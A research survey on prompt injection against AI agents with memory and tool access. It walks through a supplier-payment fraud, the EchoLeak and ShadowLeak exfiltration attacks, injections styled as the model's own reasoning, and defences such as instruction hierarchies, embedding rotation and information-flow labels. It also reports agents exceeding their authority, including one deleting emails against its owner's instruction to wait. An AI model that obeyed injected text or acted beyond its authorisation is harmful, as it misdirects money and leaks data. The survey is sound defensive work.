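# Open research problems in securing AI agents with persistent memory and broad tool access

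## What an agent with memory and tools is, and how attackers reach it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail search, a web browser, a calendar, a program that runs code, or a bank's payment service. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is text or records that the agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. A chatbot's mistakes give its user bad answers, while an agent can also send mail or move money by mistake. If the agent writes a mistake into its memory, the mistake can recur in later sessions.

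Agents are hard to secure mainly because they read text from people who aren't entitled to instruct them. Security engineers call the few people who are entitled to do so the agent's principals. For a personal assistant, these are usually the owner and, within limits, the company that built it. Far more people can put text in front of the agent, since anyone who knows the owner's address can send an email and anyone can publish a web page. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent acts only on its principals' instructions while it reads everyone else's text.

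### One cycle of an agent

For example, a small-business owner might have a personal AI assistant with memory and access to their mail, calendar, web browser and payments. The owner might ask it to pay the invoices due this week.

A program around the model, usually called the runtime, assembles the context window, which is the sequence of text the model reads before producing each output. The runtime puts in the developer's standing instructions, then a description of each tool, perhaps some notes from memory, and the owner's request. If the model's output has the form of a tool call, such as the name of the mail search tool with "invoice" as its argument, the runtime runs the tool under the owner's login and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context, and the loop repeats until it produces a plain answer for the owner.

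In symbols, let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the model's output and $o_t$ the result that the tool returns. Then

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \,\Vert\, a_t \,\Vert\, o_t$$

where $\Vert$ joins pieces of text end to end. A stranger's email enters as part of some $o_t$. One step later it sits in the same sequence as the owner's request, and models sometimes obey instructions they find there, for reasons that lie in how they process text.

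*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common division of an agent's abilities into planning, memory and tool use. In planning, the model often alternates between written reasoning and actions, revising its next step after each result. Short-term memory is what the context window holds. Longer-term memory is stored outside the model, typically in plain files or a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning.

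Suppose the assistant has paid the invoices. Before the session ends, it may call another tool to save a note recording the supplier, the account number and that the payment was made by transfer. The next session starts with a fresh context. When the owner mentions the supplier again, the runtime searches the saved notes and adds the matching one to the model's context. If only the note's text was saved, nothing in the new context shows whether the account number came from the owner, a signed contract or an email.

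Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that lists tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its arguments. Any agent that supports the protocol can read the list and call the tools. The descriptions go into the agent's context window, so whoever writes a description is also writing instructions for the agent, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*.

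### The supplier's new bank account

An attacker now emails the owner, posing as a supplier the owner has paid for years, and claims that the supplier has changed banks and future payments should go to a new account. Fraudsters have long sent emails like this to human bookkeepers. Here, the assistant finds the email while searching the owner's mail for invoices.

The most direct harm is a misdirected payment in the same session. The real supplier's invoice is due, and the assistant puts the newer account number it has just read into the payment call. The owner sees a report that the invoice is paid, but not that the money went to the wrong account.

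The email can also cause harm later. If no invoice is due this week, the assistant may only update its note on the supplier. Weeks afterwards, the owner asks for a payment, the runtime retrieves the note, and the assistant pays the attacker without reading the email in that session. An inspection of that session alone would show the assistant following its records correctly.

Or, if the business has a bookkeeping agent, the assistant may send it a message about the changed account. The bookkeeping agent receives the claim from another agent inside the firm and has no contact with the stranger who made it. It may have payment rights that the assistant lacks.

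The email can consist of one false statement of fact, which a filter that looks for commands would miss. The attacker may also add text telling the assistant to update its records and say nothing to the owner. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) includes instructions hidden in the tools that a model uses as well as in its data, and notes that an attack may need no input from the user. A false statement alone falls outside a strict reading of the definition, but the money still ends up in the same account, so a defence that stops only commands leaves the owner exposed.

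Telling the assistant to ignore whatever it reads in email would not work, because suppliers really do change banks. People also want agents to adjust to what they find. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose user asks for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the page, finds that the issue depends on a second one, and summarises both. Text on the web page changed what the agent did, in a way the user welcomes. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the triggering text came from and how large a change it caused, both of which are hard to check in current agents.

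### Integrity, authority and the trusted parts of the system

The assistant that pays the attacker is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else. The textbook case is a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to the system's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write debugging output to that file, and it overwrote the bills without the user having to break into anything. Similarly, the attacker in the supplier example never learns the owner's password or logs in to the bank. The assistant makes the payment with the owner's authority, so the bank has no obvious reason to refuse it.

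Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means that untrusted input does not corrupt trusted data or actions, from confidentiality, which means that secrets do not reach people who have no right to them. Such an attack can violate either or both. The supplier email violates only integrity, because it changes where the money goes but reveals nothing to the attacker. If it had instead made the assistant reply with last year's invoices, it would have violated confidentiality too. An agent that cannot send data out cannot leak secrets, but a stranger's text can still corrupt its records. When injected text does cause a leak, integrity has usually failed first, because the text had to change the agent's behaviour before any data could leave.

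A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Engineers try to keep it small and predictable. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a hardware feature that marks regions of memory as data, so that the processor never runs their contents as a program. In many agents, the language model is part of the trusted computing base, because only its good behaviour prevents a hostile email from triggering a payment. Yet a model trained never to do something may still do it, with a probability that depends on the input.

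A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every tool call against a policy and allows or denies it. The policy specifies which calls are acceptable, and with which arguments. In the supplier case, the monitor would receive a payment call with a payee, an account number and an amount. It would have no record that the account number came from a stranger's email unless another part of the system supplied that information.

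Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a second language model that serves as the monitor and correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. They point out that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better than that.

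Researchers compare defences by attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without a defence. Both measures are needed because an assistant that refuses to open any email has an attack success rate of zero against the supplier fraud but cannot pay invoices. AgentDojo, a test suite of simulated tasks with planted injections, lets researchers measure both on the same agent.

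### EchoLeak, an attack on a deployed assistant

The best-documented attack of this kind on a commercial product is EchoLeak, which the security group Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read an employee's mail and every file the employee could access. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from Aim Labs' disclosure. The attacker it describes has no account at the victim's company, cannot query Copilot, and can only send email.

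The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about internal matters, its search for relevant material retrieved both the email and confidential documents. Copilot then wrote an answer that included a web address containing some of the confidential data. The employee's software automatically contacted that address to display the answer, sending the data with the request. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, although someone did have to use Copilot in the normal way.

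Microsoft already had a classifier for spotting injected instructions, a filter that removed external links from answers, and a rule limiting which sites Copilot's interface could contact. The attack chain got past all three. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and expects it to turn up in other assistants that search documents before answering.

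Aim Labs built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May, and on 11 June the flaw entered the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a stranger's email could extract data from a widely sold product despite several safeguards, but it doesn't show how often criminals do this.

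The same pattern appeared outside Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with a connected Gmail account. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to a web address. The researchers reported that the attack worked in every one of their repeated controlled tests. The request left from the service's side, so the victim's browser and company network might have recorded nothing.

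### An always-on assistant with wide access

Copilot could read a lot but do fairly little when Aim Labs attacked it, whereas OpenClaw can do far more. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own machines and talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar apps. It works with whichever language model the user chooses. Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic asked for a change, and renamed it OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*.

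Researchers at the security company Bitsight counted 679 OpenClaw installations reachable from the open internet on 27 January 2026 and 31,674 on 8 February, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. These installations were not necessarily compromised, and the count excludes installations shielded from the internet.

Jin and colleagues describe a continuously running gateway that receives messages from all connected channels and routes them into sessions. A runtime assembles the context and calls the model. Tools give the agent access to files, the browser and messaging. Users can add skills, which are folders of instructions and code, often written by strangers, from a public collection called ClawHub. Sessions persist, so text from one exchange can shape a later one. Each part gives an attacker a way in: a message in a chat channel, a web page or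 document that the agent fetches, a malicious skill, a device posing as one of the owner's, or another person who shares the same installation. Each route has preconditions. For example, the agent must read a hostile web page, or someone must install a hostile skill, before it can have any effect.

OpenClaw's own guidance lists running arbitrary shell commands, reading and writing files, and sending messages among the things the assistant can do. The guidance assumes one trusted owner per gateway. If several people can message the same agent, each of them can direct its use of the same permissions. This risk, which the guidance calls delegated tool authority, is the confused deputy problem.

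The default settings mainly restrict who can message the agent. On most chat channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. That would stop a stranger from messaging the assistant about a supplier's bank account, but the stranger could still reach it by emailing the owner if the owner has asked it to go through the mail. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* states that even when only the owner can message the agent, any untrusted content it reads can carry hostile instructions.

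OpenClaw has counterparts to the later stages of the supplier fraud. It writes session transcripts to disk. One of its built-in tools creates scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends, so a single bad session can leave a recurring action as well as a false note. Messaging between agents is on by default, and any agent may message any other unless the owner sets a list of permitted pairs.

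OpenClaw's maintainers and Microsoft define a vulnerability differently. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a catalogue number and a near-maximum severity score. OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports that show only a prompt injection, with no bypass of the access rules or the sandbox (an isolated environment for running tools), because they already assume that attackers can manipulate the model. EchoLeak might still have qualified under their rules, because it also bypassed a restriction on outside connections. But their position is awkward for owners, because it means the software is working as designed when a stranger's email persuades an assistant with permission to make payments to pay the wrong account.

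Wide access is also dangerous without an attacker. In early 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted hundreds of emails from her inbox although she had told it to wait for her confirmation. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction to wait was just more text in the model's input, and no separate mechanism enforced it.

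### What people plant on the public web

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak came from researchers. To find out what other people are attempting, Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It published the results in *AI threats in the wild* on 23 April 2026. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the page's own subject, and people reviewed what remained. The Gemini step mattered a good deal because most of the raw matches were research papers, blog posts and teaching material about prompt injection.

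Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden text that made visiting assistants change their tone, as a joke. Others asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries or to recommend their business over its competitors. Some wanted to keep agents away, and one of those sent agents to a page that streams text without end. Google also found a few attempts to steal data, and several pages with commands meant to delete users' files, though it judged those commands unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

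Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. The post gives no page counts, so the rise could be from a very small base, and two points in time are weak evidence of a trend. Google expects the number and sophistication of attacks to grow because agents have become more capable, and so more worth attacking, and because attackers have begun to automate their work.

The scan has limits, some of which Google names. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a search that starts from known phrases can miss new wording. The scan also counts only the instructions people have planted, so it can't show how many agents read or obeyed them. It would miss the supplier fraud, both because the email is private and because it need not contain any phrase that looks like an instruction to a machine.

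## Why language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data

### One sequence of tokens

The supplier's email and the owner's request reach the model in the same form. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the whole context window into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The word "pay" has the same embedding in the supplier's email as in the owner's request.

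The runtime labels each stretch of text with special tokens called role markers, which identify it as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, the model's own reasoning, its reply, or a tool result. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these markers back to a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce another question. People got answers by laying out the prompt like a script, with "User:" and "Assistant:" before the lines. Developers later replaced those words with reserved tokens that software inserts, and added more roles as they needed them. They now rely on role markers for security, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

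A role marker affects the output only through the same learned computation as every other token. The main step in that computation is attention, in which the model updates the vector at one position by taking a weighted sum over the positions it can see. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum by source:

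$$\tilde h_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j$$

Here $T$ is the set of trusted positions and $U$ the set of untrusted ones, $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$ in the previous layer, $W_V$ is a matrix fixed in training, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight that position $c$ gives to position $j$. Training can teach a model to give commands in a tool result little influence over its next action. But the model computes the weights from each new text, so an attacker who wrote part of that text can influence them. Setting the weights on all untrusted positions to zero would not help, because the assistant has to read the invoice to learn the amount.

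### Why the older cures do not carry over

Programs that query databases in the language SQL had the same problem separating instructions from data, and engineers largely fixed it. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's entry straight into the SQL text, so a well-placed quotation mark in the entry can end the value early, and the database runs the rest as a command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's entry fills the blank, so nothing in the entry can change that structure.

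Processors had a similar weakness because they keep programs and data in the same memory. An attacker could send more input than a program had room for, overwrite neighbouring memory with machine code, and get the processor to run it. A hardware feature that marks memory as data lets the operating system prevent any page from being both writable and executable. Pant and colleagues date the hardware support to 2003, about three decades after researchers first described the flaw. They also point out that this protection stopped only some attacks and that engineers needed several other defences.

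Both fixes work because the machine already treats running an instruction and handling a value as different operations. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no such distinction. In his account, it only predicts the next token from the text so far, even when some of that text is labelled "data".

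Natural language also has no grammar that distinguishes instructions from data. "Send the figures to Anna" is a command when the owner types it. In an email the owner wants summarised, it is information to report. If the owner has said "do whatever Anna's email asks", it is a command again. The words are the same each time, so no parser could classify them without knowing who wrote them and what the owner wants.

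### Measuring separation

Researchers had no agreed way to say how badly a model mixes the two until Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a definition. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, that returns a probability distribution over outputs. Take a task $s$, some data $d$, and a short extra task $x$, which they call a probe. The separation score is

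$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the test cases come and $\mathcal{D}$ measures how different two distributions are. A model that separates well carries out the probe when it is among the instructions and merely processes it when it is in the data, so the two distributions differ and the score is high. A model that just joins its two inputs together scores zero.

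Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the test uses a witness, a word that should appear only if the model carried out the probe. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch. The passage ends with a probe asking what a group of crows is called, and the witness is "murder". GPT-4 judged the sentiment negative and then added that a group of crows is called a murder, so it failed.

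The practical score is the share of probes that a model ignores when they are in the data, counting only the probes it carries out when they are among the instructions. For example, if a model carries out 80 of 100 probes placed among the instructions, and still carries out 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, it ignores 20 of the 80 and scores 25%.

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. On 9,160 cases, GPT-4 scored 20.8% and seven smaller open models averaged 37.5%. Careful wording of the prompt raised GPT-4 to 95.3% but the open models only to 52.6%. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised the open models to 95.5%, but it also made them less useful. When the probes were genuine instructions, the share they carried out fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Even at its best score, GPT-4 acted on roughly 400 probes it should have ignored, and these were harmless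 trivia questions, not designed to get past a defence.

### Training a model to rank its sources

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool results. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), they fine-tuned a model on invented conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked sources, and it became better at following the higher-ranked one. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats prompt injection, system prompt theft, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) as failures of this hierarchy whenever they lead the model to act against a higher-priority instruction.

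StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published the same year, uses two channels instead of a ranking. The software puts instructions and data into separate blocks enclosed by reserved tokens, and developers fine-tune the model to follow only the instruction block. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this requires retraining the model and changing how programs call it, which is difficult for a company that rents a closed model.

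SecAlign (2025) uses preference training on pairs of answers to inputs that contain an injected command. In each pair, one answer does the user's task and the other obeys the injection. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. *ResumeShield* (2026), which deals with hidden instructions in job applications, calls separation by fine-tuning the strongest evidence that separate channels for instructions and data can work.

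Work on instruction hierarchies has continued in 2026, including *IH-Challenge*, which provides training data meant for frontier models. But good scores on hierarchy tests may not transfer to agents. *IH-Benchmark* notes that even IHEval, a broad earlier test that includes tool results, supplies prewritten tool calls instead of letting the model choose its own in a working environment.

Ye and colleagues investigated whether a model resists an injected command because it detects that the text came from a tool or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to new attacks. To find out, they wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only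 the effect of the marker.

They then ran the classifier on real conversations. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it classified text written in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%. That probability was 83% with the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. In four open models, text that sounded like a user but carried a tool marker was still classified as user text, with a probability of 76% to 88%. A passage's style, which an attacker controls, therefore seems to matter much more than its marker.

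How strongly text registered as user-like also predicted the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the command stayed the same and only the words around it changed. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group that registered as least user-like and 70% of the time in the most user-like group. The surrounding words might also have raised compliance in some other way, but the relationship held even among framings that all claimed to come from the user. A bigger limitation is that the measurements cover only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, because the classifier needs access to a model's internals.

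The same experiments show that training gives some protection against plain injected commands. These succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model in the agent test except gpt-oss-20b, where 26% succeeded. When the injected text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised known attacks instead of learning to track where text came from. This fits their observation that attackers who adapt to a defence often beat models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

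### Marking data inside the model

Role markers are weak partly because the tokens between them carry no mark of their own. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks every token as instruction or data. The method splits each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. Instruction tokens keep their ordinary embeddings. The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is at right angles to it, so the word "pay" has clearly different embeddings as an instruction and as data. The surrounding software chooses between them according to where the text came from, and nothing written in an email can change that choice. Developers can add the rotation to an existing model and then fine-tune the model on ordinary tasks.

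On six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models given role markers and a warning in the prompt, with little loss of usefulness in most cases. Although the fine-tuning included no attacks, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in text. On two harder sets it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%, though the oldest model, Llama 2 7B, did slightly worse than before on the second.

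Another experiment suggests that the rotation itself caused the improvement. When the injected words had instruction embeddings instead of data embeddings, a trained ASIDE model carried out the injection almost twice as often. ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned offset to data embeddings, made almost no difference to indirect attacks on average. A classifier could distinguish instructions from data perfectly in the first layer of an ISE model, but less well in later layers.

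In ASIDE the distinction lasted much better, and yet some attacks still worked. A model can apparently contain reliable information about where a token came from and still act on the wrong text. This bears on a proof that Pant and colleagues offer, in a preprint, that no model of the usual design can guarantee protection by itself. Suppose an observer sees one internal vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

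$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}\big)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 if the distributions never overlap. For ordinary embeddings the overlap is obvious, since both kinds of text use the same words. For the deeper layers Pant and colleagues assume it, and ASIDE's results make that assumption look doubtful for models built to keep the two apart.

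The other steps of the argument don't depend on the overlap. Untrusted text still influences decisions through attention, and no finite amount of training can guarantee how a model will behave across the unlimited ways to encode the same message. The conclusion is that nobody can promise perfect protection from inside such a model, though the failure rate could still be very low. This conclusion doesn't cover designs that block untrusted text from reaching the decision or that give the decision to a separate program.

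The property in the proof is also narrower than an assistant's owner would want. It requires decisions about tool calls and memory to depend on what untrusted text means, not on how someone encoded it. A false statement about a bank account is part of the email's meaning, so an assistant with this property could still pay the fraudster.

Newer proposals try to give the marks more influence over the model. *Heads of Security* (October 2026) moves the intervention into the attention step, using learned gates. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists typed context regions and non-executable data blocks among the directions worth pursuing, but warns that the labels must change what the model does.

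### Instructions that an agent ought to follow

If one of these methods worked perfectly, the model would never act on an instruction in its data, and the assistant would be much less useful. It could not follow the documentation of an unfamiliar tool and would have to ignore the linked GitLab issue that a user would want it to open. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that notes in memory and installed skills are instructions by design.

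An attack also does not need to contain an instruction, as the supplier fraud showed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. An agent that disregards such statements will refuse genuine refunds, and one that accepts them will pay false ones. The agent needs to know whether the approval happened, which it cannot learn by separating instructions from data.

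The test used 4,200 pairs of invented business emails that differed in only one clause. One version falsely claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply, while the other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model should not have replied to any of the emails. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign-70B, the same model after training against injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%.

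This result has limits. The false claim added only three or four percentage points for either model, so most of the failure came from overlooking what the user had asked for, which happened even when the email made no false claim. The system prompt also allowed the agent to act on its own when it thought that appropriate, a situation SecAlign's training may not have covered. On an older set of human-written injections, neither model sent anything. But when the user asked for suspicious content to be reported, SecAlign-70B flagged 54.6% of the injections, compared with 89.8% for the original model. SecAlign trains the model to disregard commands in its data, and this may have made it worse at noticing them.

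An agent can also treat permission for one task as permission for another, even with no attacker involved. In a second experiment, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked the agent to do an internal task, which its user had authorised, and to message the outsider, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent it in 12%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Clear instructions evidently help a good deal, but people seldom spell out everything they have not authorised.

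Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit that applies however good the model is. An agent can have exactly the same information in two different situations, one where the supplier really has changed banks and one where a fraudster has written the identical email. Because the agent cannot tell them apart, it must pay with the same probability $p$ in both. It then wrongly pays the fraudster with probability $p$ and wrongly refuses the supplier with probability $1-p$. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

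A human bookkeeper who had only the email would face the same limit. Businesses deal with it by phoning the supplier on a number they already have, which gives the bookkeeper different information in the two cases. The theorem applies only where the agent has no way to check, and it doesn't show how often that happens. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such cases to become more common as agents do more without supervision.

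### What a filter can and cannot catch

Another approach is to block hostile text before the model reads it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, on their paired emails. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random hostile example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was hard because the emails were written to avoid typical injection phrases and the classifiers weren't given the user's request.

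Attackers can also reword an attack to evade a filter that looks for known phrases. David C advises against relying on lists of banned text because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A second language model handles rewording better, but *ResumeShield* cites work showing that such a detector is itself prone to following the instructions it is supposed to catch.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect. If secure time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some model can be attacked with hostile prompts that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones. Time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a long, predictable amount of computation to open. The attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has enough computing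 time to open but the filter does not. The theorem does not show that every deployed model is vulnerable, and it does not apply to filters with as much computing power as the model. In practice, operators want filters to use little computation, so the gap in computing power is a realistic assumption.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper $D$ that rewrites inputs before the model sees them and leaves every safe input unchanged. If $D$ turns a hostile text $u$ into a safe text $v$, then $u$ and $v$ both produce the same output, because $D(v) = v$. A wrapper that removes every danger must therefore lose some information. This is often harmless, since the owner would want a hidden command deleted from an invoice. It matters when the deleted sentence might have been true, such as the one about the new bank account.

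### Lower risk without a guarantee

The argument for continuing to train models is that training keeps making attacks harder. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent and let it test each attack in a simulator, where it could see the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before choosing a final version. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against successful attacks and adjusts the safeguards around it. The company hopes that its greater computing power and access to reasoning hidden from users will help it find new attacks before outsiders do.

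OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It still expects the real-world risk to keep falling, and its long-term aim is for users to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who understands security. That level of trust may well be achievable for many tasks. However, the post gives no attack success rates from before or after the training, so readers cannot judge how far the risk has fallen.

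David C agrees that there may never be a complete fix. He thinks a lower failure rate is worth having, but that designers should assume an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and should limit the damage with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that it may be a poor use for a language model. Ye and colleagues give a reason to doubt that training alone will catch up with attackers. If models resist by recognising known attacks, developers have to anticipate each new one, and a model that treats every request to upload a file as suspicious will also obstruct the owner's legitimate requests.

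For an assistant that only summarises public web pages, the reduction in risk that OpenAI describes may be enough. An assistant that can make payments is a harder case, because an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing someone's text has only the privileges that person would have. The supplier's email could not then trigger a payment, but neither could a genuine invoice sent by email. To pay the genuine invoice and refuse the other request, the system needs a record outside the model of where each account number came from.

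## Tracking where an instruction came from

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control is an established way to track where data came from. Software labels each piece of data that enters the system, works out a label for anything computed from it, and checks the labels against a policy before any action that matters. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents.

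In the simplest version, a label has two parts. The integrity part is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and the confidentiality part is public ($L$, for low) or secret ($H$, for high). The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "may flow to", and the ordering is

$$T \sqsubseteq U, \qquad L \sqsubseteq H$$

An agent may add its owner's words to a document that already contains strangers' text, but it may not put a stranger's text where the policy requires trusted data. Similarly, it may add public facts to a secret file but not secrets to a public one.

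When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$. This is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both:

$$(i_1, c_1) \sqcup (i_2, c_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; c_1 \sqcup c_2)$$

A summary of a trusted secret contract and an untrusted public web page is therefore untrusted and secret.

An integrity label can also list everyone who might have written the data, and a confidentiality label can list everyone allowed to read it. Text that draws on two files gets the union of their writers and the intersection of their readers. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read the other, only Bob may read the combined text.

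The reference monitor uses these labels when the agent calls a tool. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential call goes ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, and data goes out through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. Ordinary code applies these rules, so the wording of an email can't change the result.

### The payment that should fail

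In the supplier fraud, the mail tool labels the body of every outside email as untrusted. The new account number comes from such an email and inherits its label. When the assistant proposes a payment to that account, the monitor computes

$$\ell(\text{payment}) = T \sqcup U = U \not\sqsubseteq T$$

where the $T$ comes from the owner's request and the $U$ from the account number. It refuses the payment without having to work out whether the sender is a fraudster. It would also refuse if the real supplier had changed banks.

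This rule is too strict for daily use because genuine invoices also arrive by email, so their amounts are untrusted. A more practical policy has a separate rule for each argument. The account number must come from a trusted source, such as a supplier record that the owner entered, while the amount may be untrusted up to some limit. Costa and colleagues do something similar for messages, where the recipient must be trusted but the text may come from a web search. Under such a policy, the assistant could pay the genuine invoice to the old account but would have to stop before paying the new one.

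### Why everything ends up untrusted

The policy depends on the software knowing which data each argument came from. In an ordinary program, it can look at the inputs to each operation. A language model offers nothing comparable. Suppose the context holds the owner's request, the supplier record and the fraudster's email, and the model proposes a payment to the old account. The number matches the record, but the email may still have influenced the amount, the choice of supplier or the decision to pay at all. The only label that is certain to be safe is the join of everything the model read:

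$$\ell(a_t) = \bigsqcup_{j \in c_t} \ell_j$$

Here $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, $a_t$ is the model's output, and $\ell_j$ is the label of item $j$ in the context. One untrusted email in the context makes the output untrusted. That output joins the context, so everything the model writes afterwards is also untrusted. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists tracking labels through language models as an open problem.

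Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks reduce task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacks. They compared an ordinary agent with the same agent under label checks, and with FIDES, their own design. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed.

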